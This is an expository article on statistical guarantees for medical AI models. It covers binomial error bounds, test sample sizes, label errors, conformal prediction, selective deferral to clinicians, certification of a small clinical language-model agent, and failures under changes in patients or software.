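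Langford recommends the exact method over the common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard deviations from the observed rate. When a test finds no errors, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, so a perfect score on 20 patients would imply that the model never fails. The exact method includes every true error rate p for which the probability of seeing no errors in n cases, (1 − p)^n, is at least 0.05. Solving for p gives an upper limit of about ln(20)/n. Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, zero errors in n cases put the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

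This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have performed an operation more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. Drug researchers use it too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 anyway, so they also planned comparisons with patients who had not received the drug.

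All these limits assume that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest. Langford calls this the method's only unverifiable assumption. It fails if, for example, 100 women contribute three mammograms each, because a model that misreads one of a woman's images will probably misread the others. The 300 images then contain less information than 300 images from different women.

The limits also assume that the developers settled on the model before the test. If they try 20 versions on the same patients and publish the best, that version may have come first by luck. Dividing the accepted 5% risk by 20 corrects for this and raises the limit after zero errors from about 3/n to about 6/n. Training poses the same problem, but it chooses among 2^32,000,000 versions instead of 20.

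### How many patients a test needs

A hospital can measure how often a model misses cancer only by testing it on patients who have cancer. To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the hospital needs 299 cancers with none missed, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If 0.6% of the women who attend screening have cancer, the hospital must screen about 50,000 women to find that many. If the model misses one cancer, the hospital needs 473 cancers, or about 79,000 women, and if it misses two, 628 cancers, or about 105,000 women.

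Even a very good model would probably fail the test with 299 cancers. If its true miss rate were 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it would get through without a miss only 22% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula that limits the risk of rejecting a good system as well as the risk of accepting a bad one:

n ≥ (z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)².

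Here p₀ is the highest acceptable error rate and p is the rate the developers expect. The values of z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good model and accepting a bad one, respectively. For risks of 20% and 5%, they are 0.84 and 1.645. With p at 0.5% and p₀ at 1%, the hospital would need about 2,000 cancers, which means screening more than 330,000 women.

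Present-day screening misses far more than 1% of cancers. In the AI group of the Swedish trial, which included about 53,000 women, screening missed roughly 80 of 420 cancers. The true miss rate is therefore below about 23%, with 95% confidence.

Many clinical test sets are much smaller. *Machine learning-based prediction model for cognitive frailty in elderly patients* reports a test set in which 44 stroke patients developed the condition the model was built to predict. If a model had identified all 44, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 6.6%.

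Predictive values also need large samples. *Development and validation of multivariable machine learning algorithms to predict risk* describes a target that at least 99% of the patients cleared by the model should be free of cancer. The developers calculated that 300 cleared patients would put the lower end of the confidence interval within two percentage points of the measured value. They expected to clear a fifth of patients, so they needed about 1,500 patients for each type of suspected cancer. If three of the 300 had cancer, the measured value would be exactly 99%, but the true value could be about 97%.

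### Errors in the reference standard

A larger test doesn't help if the answers used to mark it are wrong. Suppose that a model gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong for 3% of patients, that the reference standard is wrong for 5%, and that the two sets of mistakes are independent. Of 1,000 patients, the model misjudges 30 and the reference standard 50. They are both wrong about 1.5 patients on average, and there the two mistakes hide each other, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question agree. The model therefore appears to be wrong in the 28.5 cases where only the model errs and the 48.5 where only the reference standard errs. With e for the model's true error rate and r for the reference standard's,

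apparent error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.7%.

Testing more patients would give an ever more precise estimate of 7.7%, which is more than twice the true rate. A perfect model would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. If the hospital knows r, it can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

e = (apparent error − r) / (1 − 2r).

This correction fails when the model's mistakes are related to those in the reference standard, as when a model has learned to copy errors in its labels. If all of the model's errors fell on patients whom the reference standard also got wrong, its apparent error rate would be 5% − 3% = 2%, lower than its true rate of 3%. A hospital that knows nothing about the overlap can conclude only that the true error rate is no higher than the apparent rate plus r. With an apparent rate of 7.7%, the upper limit is 12.7%, before allowing for chance.

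Tests that permit no misses are especially sensitive to bad labels. Suppose that each of the 299 biopsies labelled as cancer had a 1% chance of being wrongly labelled. A flawless model would clear the healthy women among them, about three on average, and the hospital would record each as a missed cancer. The model would pass only if all 299 labels were right, and the chance of that is about 5%. To confirm a very low error rate, a hospital therefore needs a reference standard with an even lower error rate. The chest X-ray labels that Rafferty and Rajan checked could not support such a test, because radiologists rejected most of the pneumonia labels.

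### Symons and Horner's objection

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that statistics cannot bound the average error rate of complex software. Apart from trivial cases, they say, nobody can characterise the distribution of errors in a program longer than a few hundred lines.

Their argument starts from conditional instructions, such as "if the patient is under 18, go to line 100; otherwise continue". Each two-way choice can double the number of paths that a program may follow from start to finish. Symons and Horner estimate that ordinary software has one such choice about every ten lines, so a 1,000-line program has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing one path per second would take around 10^13 times the age of the universe. They put the longest typical program that anyone could test completely at about 300 lines. (They give such a program roughly 10^8 paths.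 The correct figure, 2^30, is about ten times higher, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

Scientists who cannot examine everything normally take a random sample. Symons and Horner argue that this is not generally possible for software, because standard statistics requires random variables, and conditional instructions prevent random variables from describing a program's errors. They add that even if statistics did apply, the necessary sample would grow exponentially with the number of paths through the program. The only remaining option would be to test every path, which is infeasible.

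The argument also applies to learned models. Many neural networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative, which works like a conditional instruction. A network with 1,000 of these units can have up to 2^1,000 combinations of active and inactive units.

Symons and Horner point out that a pacemaker might disturb the heart's rhythm if its software entered an untested path. Manufacturers typically keep pacemaker software simple for this reason, but experimental pacemakers that doctors can control over the internet have far too many paths to test.

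#### The reply from random sampling

A hospital can sample patients instead of paths through the program. It draws patients at random from those it treats, runs the program on each, and marks each answer right or wrong. Because the patients are chosen at random, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, however the program works inside. That distribution depends on the number of patients and the error rate, but not on the number of paths.

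The bound includes errors on paths that the test never reached. If the paths that lead to errors together handled more than 1% of patients, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of those patients more than 95% of the time. A path that handles one patient in ten million will probably go untested, but it can add at most one ten-millionth to the average error rate.

Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider a similar proposal, soak testing, in which engineers run a program for a long time and analyse the errors statistically. They accept that longer use seems to justify more confidence. But they object that the results describe only the behaviour seen during the test, which exercises a tiny fraction of the paths through the program, and do not show how errors are distributed in the software itself.

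That is correct if the "error distribution" is a map of which inputs cause errors. But a hospital can estimate the average error rate without that map, just as a pollster can estimate the result of an election without knowing how each voter decides. The claim about exponentially growing samples also doesn't apply to the average. Symons and Horner calculate the sample needed to check whether errors follow a normal distribution across the entire space of paths, and estimating an average doesn't require that check.

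Their 2014 paper raises another obstacle, that testers would have to prove their sample was random by comparing its members with one another. But a sample is random because of how the testers drew it, for instance with a random number generator. Comparing the patients afterwards could neither prove that they were drawn at random nor substitute for drawing them that way.

The reply therefore works for an average error rate in the population the hospital sampled. It doesn't show which patients the program will fail, and it gives little protection against a rare path with terrible consequences. Symons and Horner's example of an airbag controller still applies. Engineers need not test it at 300 miles per hour, but if they don't, they won't know what it would do at that speed.

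### Very low failure rates

Random sampling stops being practical when the acceptable failure rate is tiny. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how soon this happens. They were NASA researchers concerned with systems such as aircraft controls. Like the reply to Symons and Horner, their calculation ignores the inside of the program and assumes that it fails with the same probability p on every input. If it receives K inputs an hour for t hours, then

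probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

A typical requirement for such a system was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail about once every 10^10 hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

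Butler and Finelli looked for ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they cite, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight's requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

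Another way is to have three separately written programs vote on each decision. If each failed once in a million runs and their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But testing cannot confirm that the failures are independent, because programs that failed together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing. An audit of a doctor and a model has the same difficulty at much higher error rates.

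For a diagnostic model, the relevant error rate is usually per patient rather than per hour. Showing that a model errs for fewer than one patient in a million requires testing it on three million patients without an error. If each scan took a tenth of a second, a computer could process them all in three and a half days. The obstacle would be establishing the correct diagnosis for every patient. Butler and Finelli similarly note that when a system receives inputs slowly in use, engineers can test it much faster than real time, but only if they can also determine the right answers.

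Testing is therefore still worthwhile for diagnostic models, most of which make errors often enough to measure with a few hundred or a few thousand cases. Their result matters more for devices that act continuously. To show that a pacemaker's software has a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without such a failure, or 3,400 pacemakers running for a year. A manufacturer could collect that evidence once the device was in wide use, but patients would bear the risk in the meantime.

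### What a bound covers

A bound from random testing applies to the average error rate of one version of the software in one population. Even if a model errs for fewer than 1% of patients, the risk of error for a particular patient may be higher than 1%. Guarantees for single predictions need other methods.

A bound on the average error rate also does not rule out hidden subgroups like those Bissoto and colleagues found in chest X-rays. Wiesbrock's remedy is to test each group separately, which requires a very large sample. Showing that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers in each of ten groups would take at least 2,990 cancers. If cancer were equally common in all the groups, that would mean screening about 500,000 women.

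The same model can have different average error rates in different populations. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% at the real ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. Hospitals likewise differ in their mix of easy and hard cases, so a bound from one hospital may not hold at another, or at the same hospital after its patients change. Testers who know how common each type of case is can reweight their results, but only for the types they thought to record.

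The version includes everything that affects the answer, such as the cut-off for flagging a patient and the software that prepares the image. If any of these changes, the old errors were counted on a different system. A hospital can test the new version on stored cases that already have a confirmed diagnosis, which is much cheaper than recruiting new patients. But if the developers see the results each time and use them to adjust the model, the stored cases gradually become training data, and the hospital will need new ones.

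## Error guarantees for single predictions

A bound on the average error rate is of limited help to a doctor treating a particular patient. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient that, given the patient's age, family history and symptoms, a drug should lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 mmHg. Such forecasts could be right for 95% of all patients and still be wrong for everyone under 25. A 22-year-old would want to know how often the forecasts are right for people of that age, which the 95% figure does not measure.

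Many models attach a probability to each answer, but those probabilities can be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, corrects for this by checking the probabilities on patients whose diagnosis the clinic already knows. It outputs a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the true answer. Each patient gets their own set, but the guarantee is an average over patients.

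### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains for newcomers. Suppose a skin clinic has a model that uses a photograph to assign a probability to each of several diagnoses. The clinic also has biopsy results for 99 patients whose data the developers did not use for training. It wants a set of diagnoses that contains the true one for at least 90% of patients, so the error rate it accepts, α, is 0.1. It then takes three steps.

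1. For each of the 99 patients, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. It sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 is 90, so the threshold is the 90th score.
3. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis as if it were the true one, and outputs all those that score no higher than the threshold.

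If the 90th score is 0.75, the output set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 25%. For a patient with a 92% probability of a harmless mole, the set contains only that diagnosis. For a patient with 55% for melanoma, 30% for a harmless mole and 15% for everything else, it contains both melanoma and a harmless mole, so the doctor can see that the photograph was not enough to decide between them.

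The 90% guarantee comes from counting. The new patient's set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the score of that diagnosis is no higher than the 90th of the 99 earlier scores. Put the new patient's score among the others, which makes 100, and assume that no two are equal. If the order in which the patients arrived carries no information, the new score is equally likely to be the lowest, the highest or anything in between. It has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the set contains the truth. In general,

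probability that the set contains the truth = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Statisticians call this condition exchangeability. It holds when the old and new patients are random draws from the same population, and it can fail when, for example, the clinic buys a different camera.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the model works or how accurate it is, but a bad model produces larger sets than a good one. Take a model that answers a yes-or-no question by picking the probability of disease at random between 0% and 100%. With many calibration patients and a 90% target, the threshold will be about 0.9, so the set includes any answer with a probability of at least 10%. About 80% of patients get the set "ill or healthy", which always contains the truth but tells the doctor nothing new. The other 20% get a single answer, which is right half the time. The sets therefore contain the truth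 for 80% + 10% = 90% of patients, yet a doctor who acted only on the single answers would be wrong about half of those patients. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore recommend checking separately how often sets of each size contain the truth.

The method also needs a minimum number of calibration patients. With a 90% target and only eight patients, the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to output every possible diagnosis. Nine patients are enough for a 90% target, and 99 for a 99% target.

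Meeting the minimum doesn't make the result dependable, because the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration groups the clinic could have drawn. A different 99 patients would have given a different threshold. With a 90% target, 19 out of 20 such groups would give thresholds at which between about 83% and 95% of future patients have a set that contains the truth. With 1,000 calibration patients, the share would usually be between 88% and 92%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, warn that a 90% target may give closer to 85% when the calibration group is small. They favour full conformal prediction, which uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. It wastes less data but requires refitting the model for each possible answer for each new patient, so they first discard the least likely answers to reduce the work.

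*Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (Zhang, 2026) applied the split method to data from health checks in Guangzhou. With 437 people for calibration and a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the recorded diagnosis for 91.3% of the test group. The recorded diagnoses came from ultrasound, which Zhang says detects fewer than 65% of mild cases. The guarantee therefore applies to the ultrasound result, and some people whose set was counted as correct probably had a fatty liver that the ultrasound missed.

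### Capping a chosen error

A guarantee that covers only the overall error rate can be worthless when a disease is rare. In the earlier screening example, a program that gave every woman a set containing only "healthy" would meet a 99% target but miss every cancer.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. The clinic first chooses a loss, a number that says how bad the output is for one patient and that never exceeds some maximum B. It also needs a setting, λ, that makes the output more cautious as it increases. For missed cancers, the calibration cases would be women with cancer, the loss would be 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and raising λ would lower the score at which the model flags a mammogram. The clinic then uses the least cautious setting that satisfies

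n/(n + 1) × average loss on the n calibration cases + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term accounts for the next patient, whose loss is unknown, by assuming the maximum loss, B. With 99 cancers, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the average loss can be at most 9/99, so the clinic lowers the cut-off until the model misses at most nine. This is the same rule as before, because catching 90 of the 99 cancers puts the threshold at the 90th score. The model then has at most a 10% chance of missing cancer in the next woman who has it.

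That 10% is again an average over calibration groups, so it is a weaker guarantee than the binomial bounds in the previous section. With 99 cancers, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that the chosen setting's true miss rate is above 15%. A clinic that wants 95% confidence that its cap holds has to choose a more cautious setting or collect more cases.

The method is more useful when an answer can be partly wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the outline left out, and they capped its average at 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on another 781, repeating this for 1,000 random splits of the images. The average loss was 9.87%. However, the cap does not limit harm as strictly as it limits missing pixels, because it would allow the program to miss one polyp in ten completely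 if it outlined the other nine perfectly. The cap also does not limit false alarms, so a program could satisfy it by marking the whole image.

The proof requires a loss that never rises as the output becomes more cautious. Missed cancers meet this condition, because flagging more women cannot cause the model to miss more cancers. A weighted total of missed cancers and false recalls doesn't, because flagging more women reduces missed cancers but increases false recalls. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for losses that can rise in this way, their procedure can exceed the cap by almost any amount, up to the maximum loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for some of these losses, with applications including tumour outlines and models that answer only some cases.

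### Why the guarantee is only an average

Suppose that a conformal method's sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population, and for 45% of the rest. The overall figure is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%.

The method meets its 90% guarantee overall, yet for patients in the smaller group, the set omits the true diagnosis more than half the time. Statisticians call a guarantee about the overall rate marginal. A conditional guarantee would ensure a rate of at least 90% for every combination of age, symptoms, test results and any other model inputs.

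No method can give a useful conditional guarantee without further assumptions. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, as Barber and colleagues recount. If a method's conditional guarantee holds for every possible population, its interval must have infinite average length for almost every patient whose measurements vary continuously. The doctor in the blood-pressure example could not use such an interval to narrow down the patient's blood pressure.

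The reason is that a clinic has almost certainly never seen a patient with exactly the same age, weight and blood results. Data from nearly identical patients help only if similar patients have similar outcomes. This is usually a reasonable assumption, but a guarantee for every possible population must also hold where it is false. A guarantee is still possible for combinations that recur. If a model received only a patient's sex and blood group, a clinic could calibrate it separately for each combination.

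Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee, that intervals contain the true value for 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. One crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% overall. Errors would then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if they all fell in one group that made up a tenth of the population, they would affect only 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals are usually much wider than 95% intervals, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude one. This is because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common, and a guarantee for all of these groups is almost as demanding as a guarantee for each patient.

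### What group-wise guarantees recover

A clinic can get a guarantee for each group it names in advance by running the whole procedure separately in each one, with separate calibration patients and a separate threshold. In the example with 95% and 45%, this would bring both groups to about 90%. The model would be no better at diagnosing the smaller group, so those patients would get longer lists of possible diagnoses, which would at least show their doctors how uncertain its predictions are.

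Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same approach for diagnoses, where the clinic sets one threshold from patients with cancer and another from patients without it. The first threshold guarantees that "cancer" appears in the set for at least 90% of patients who have it. With the 80 cancers in the screening example, that threshold would be the 73rd score. The clinic compares each possible answer with its own threshold, so it doesn't need to know whether a new patient has cancer.

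As with testing, every extra group needs its own large sample. A clinic with 19 patients in a group can still calibrate, but the true figure for that group could easily be 80% instead of 90%. The groups also have to appear in the records, so calibrating separately by age and sex would not protect hidden groups like those Bissoto and colleagues found.

Other methods weaken the guarantee to make it more specific to the individual patient. Adaptive prediction sets use a score that adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simpler score gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets tend to include the true diagnosis too rarely for hard groups and more often than necessary for easy ones. The adaptive score corrects much of this when the probabilities are reasonably good, though it guarantees nothing for any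 particular group. Barber and colleagues modified the split method to cover groups of similar patients, and showed that its predictions become less precise as the variety of groups grows. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes further compromises, including one that assumes the scores come from a mixture of a few distributions. For a clinic, the choice is between a guarantee that needs almost no assumptions but holds only on average, and a more personal one that depends on assumptions the clinic may be unable to check.

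### Letting the model answer only some cases

A set with several diagnoses still leaves the decision to the doctor. In selective prediction, the model instead gives a single answer when it appears reliable and passes the other cases to a clinician, which is called deferral. Research on the trade-off between errors and refusals to answer goes back at least to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues introduced CoDoC, a deferral system for medical images. It learns from past cases for which the clinic has the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it works out at which scores the model is more reliable than the clinician, and it defers all other cases to the clinician. It therefore takes into account the clinician's weaknesses, which a simple confidence cut-off ignores, as well as the model's. CoDoC does not change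 the diagnostic model.

*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system that grades liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the cases between them reduced the number that needed a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%. Those percentages measure saved work, but a hospital would also need to know the error rate among the scans that no radiologist read.

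There is a limit to what any choice of cases can achieve. If a model is right about a share p of all cases and answers a share c of them, then

accuracy on the answered cases ≤ p/c, or 100% if p/c is larger.

A model that is right about 46 of 1,000 patients and answers 100 of them can be right about at most 46 of the 100, even if it picks its cases perfectly. Better confidence scores cannot raise that ceiling, because they do not create any correct answers. (Researchers call c the "coverage" of the model. They use the same word for how often a conformal set contains the truth.)

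### Certifying which cases an AI agent may answer

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a procedure for deciding in advance whether a hospital can let an AI agent answer some cases without review. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough to run on a hospital's own computer. In most of the tests, the agent questioned a simulated patient, ordered investigations and gave a diagnosis. The same model then received the evidence without the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, and rated how sufficient that evidence was.

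The researchers randomly split each collection of cases into a calibration part and a test part. In the calibration part, they set the cut-off so that the agent would answer the half of the cases with the highest ratings, then calculated a lower limit on its accuracy in that half, with a nominal confidence of 95%. If the limit was at least 95%, they certified the agent to answer similar cases. If it wasn't, they tried a version that ran each consultation five times and looked for agreement. If that also failed, the agent had to defer every case. They used the test part to check whether a certified agent's accuracy reached the target.

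They repeated this with 200 random divisions of each collection. The last three columns of the table give shares of those 200 divisions, not of patients.

| Cases | Total (calibration) | Target accuracy | Certified, met target | Certified, missed target | Deferred everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven acute illnesses | 551 (300) | 95% | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 599 (300) | 95% | 96.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
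| Many specialties | 274 (150) | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer | 181 (120) | 95% | 28.0% | 0% | 72.0% |

For the acute illnesses, the ratings separated correct diagnoses from incorrect ones well. The agent misdiagnosed 88 of the 551 patients, but only three of the 276 with the highest ratings. On the cases from many specialties, it was right about only 55% of the top-rated half. The procedure was correct to defer all of these cases, so the 0% in that row is the right result. The procedure was less successful at certifying an agent that was accurate enough. On the liver cases, the agent was right about 98.9% of the top-rated half, but it failed certification in 72% of the divisions because the calibration groups were so small.

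The 99.0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. All 200 divisions reuse the same 551 patients, and only about three of the top-rated answers were wrong. Even if all three had been in a test set with 125 answered cases, accuracy there would still have been 97.6%. A false certification was therefore close to impossible in this collection, regardless of how the procedure would perform on new patients.

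The calculation of the lower limit is also slightly lenient. An agent can be certified after 52 correct answers in a row, but one that was right only 95% of the time would achieve this about 7% of the time. The exact binomial method requires 59. Testing a second version on the same calibration cases gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge could double the risk of a false certification. The same small model also played the patient in the simulated consultations and judged every diagnosis, although a larger model agreed with 99.5% of its verdicts on the acute illnesses.

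The ratings could not reveal every kind of mistake. One patient with gallstones had an inflamed gall bladder, but the agent diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition, in its first run. The evidence was sufficient and rated highly, but the agent misread it. It gave the right diagnosis in the other four runs, so the five-run version would have helped. Repetition didn't help for 31 of the 225 patients in the cases from several specialties, because the agent was wrong in all five runs.

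A certificate for the answered cases still applies only to their average error. In the main liver collection, 156 patients had the more common of two cancers and 25 had the rarer one. Every patient in the top-rated half had the common cancer, so the certificate gave no information about how the agent would do on the rarer one. A rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms did as well as the agent on the whole collection.

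### Ultra-rare diseases

Selective prediction is limited by how often a model is right, including for rare diseases, where it might be most useful because many doctors have never seen them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on published records of patients with confirmed genetic diseases, classing a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people in a million. Eight small language models each ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in at most 4.6% of cases, so if one of them answered only 10% of cases, at most 46% of its answers could be correct. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 22.4% when it reasoned step by step. At that rate, all its answers could be correct if it answered 10% of cases, but the result doesn't show that the model can tell which of its answers are correct.

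An older kind of program did better. It compares a patient's recorded findings with profiles of 8,553 diseases, giving more weight to distinctive findings, and it diagnosed roughly a quarter of the ultra-rare cases correctly. Its accuracy was 45.8% when it answered only the 10% of cases with the highest top scores, and 81.0% when it answered only the 10% with the largest gap between the top two scores. The top score tends to rise with the number of recorded findings, whichever disease is correct, and subtracting the second score removes much of that effect.

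An observed accuracy of 81% does not guarantee a true accuracy of 80%. Jiang and colleagues calculate that certifying 80% accuracy with 90% confidence, on the tenth of cases that are answered, would take about 2,660 answered cases from about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Their whole collection had 4,780 patients. So many are needed because the observed accuracy is only one percentage point above the target, and it takes thousands of cases to show that such a small gap is not luck. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 answered cases, or 500 patients.

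Even 26,600 may be too few, because the calculation treats every patient as independent. Patients with the same disease tend to have similar findings, so the program often gets all of them right or all of them wrong. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the roughly 940 ultra-rare cases in their main sample provided only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones. Some patients also have diseases that were absent from every calibration group. When the researchers tested the cut-offs on such diseases, the error rate exceeded the set limit in 11% to 44% of trials, depending on the limit, although the method should have kept this to no more than 10% of trials.

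The 81% is uncertain. Many of the disease profiles came partly from the same publications as the patient records, which makes matching them easier than in a clinic. The researchers removed the most direct overlap before calculating the 81%, but accuracy on the answered tenth fell to about 12% under their strictest correction. A clinic also cannot tell beforehand which patients have an ultra-rare disease. A single cut-off for all the patients in the study gave 71% accuracy on the answered tenth.

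The cut-off also made the program more likely to answer for patients with long records. For the 217 patients in the sample with only one or two recorded findings, the gap was never large enough for the program to answer. It answered for about a quarter of patients with more than 15 findings. Yet its first choice was right for 19.4% of the patients with the shortest records, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. The program would be unlikely to answer for someone at a first appointment, before specialists have documented their symptoms in detail.

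## How error bounds fail when patients, hospitals or software change

Binomial bounds and conformal guarantees apply only to the patient population and the software version that a clinic tested. If either changes, a guarantee may fail completely, fail only for some patients, or still hold, depending on the kind of change.

### Kinds of change

A disease may be more or less common where a model is used than where it was tested. For example, a model tested at a cancer centre may move to a family practice, where far fewer patients have cancer. If patients with cancer have the same mix of findings in both places, and so do patients without it, the model's sensitivity and specificity carry over, but its predictive values and calibration don't.

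A hospital's mix of patients or equipment can also change, such as when it opens a clinic for older people or starts taking most of its scans on one of its two machines. If the same findings still carry the same risk of disease, a correct probability for a given patient remains correct. But the average error rate may rise, because the new mix may include more patients on whom the model often fails.

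A change in the link between findings and outcomes is more damaging. In Caruana's pneumonia data, asthma looked protective because patients with asthma received intensive care. If a hospital stopped giving them that care, patients with the same findings would be more likely to die, and the old records would understate their risk, however many there were.

Software changes break the assumption that the tested model is the one in use. Someone other than the device's maker may make the change. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many products rely on another company's AI, which that company may update after the device's release.

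### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The table shows its results for 1,000 patients in a clinic where 20% have the disease and 1,000 patients in a clinic where 2% do.

| | 20% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy and flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Ill and cleared | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy and cleared | 720 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |
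| Negative predictive value | 97.3% | 99.8% |

With π for the prevalence, the general formula is

positive predictive value = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The test makes 100 errors in each clinic, so an upper bound on its overall error rate would still hold after the move. But about five in six of its alarms would now be false, which would mislead a doctor who had learned to treat them as probably right. In practice, sensitivity often changes too, because patients at specialist hospitals tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

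Low prevalence also weakens what a conformal guarantee implies for ill patients. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, give the minimum. If prediction sets omit the truth for at most a share α of all patients, then

share of ill patients whose set includes the disease ≥ 1 − α/π.

With a 90% target, coverage among ill patients is at least 50% when a fifth of patients are ill. When 2% are ill, the formula gives a negative number, so the guarantee would hold even if the sets omitted the disease for every ill patient.

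### Measured failures

The best-known example is a sepsis model that the records company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the change of hospital doesn't explain the whole gap. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

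Several studies from 2026 measured how well formal guarantees hold in new settings. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to recognise chronic kidney disease, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. Among the 61 test patients, all five models ranked everyone with the disease above everyone without it. The models' conformal sets, the sets of possible diagnoses they gave for each patient, were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so for 80% to 98% of the test patients, but for only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from a Boston hospital. The logistic regression model's sets each contained just one diagnosis for the Boston patients. It was right for 23.7% of them, exactly the share who had kidney disease, so calling everyone ill would have given the same result.

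The Boston test was unusually harsh. Kidney disease was much rarer there than among the Indian patients (24% instead of 62.5%), and seven of the 24 inputs, including several urine tests, were missing. Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. The Boston labels came from blood tests during a single admission, which can't reliably separate chronic disease from a temporary kidney injury. Eniolade calls the exercise a stress test, not an external validation. It shows how badly a guarantee can fail without measuring how badly guarantees usually fail.

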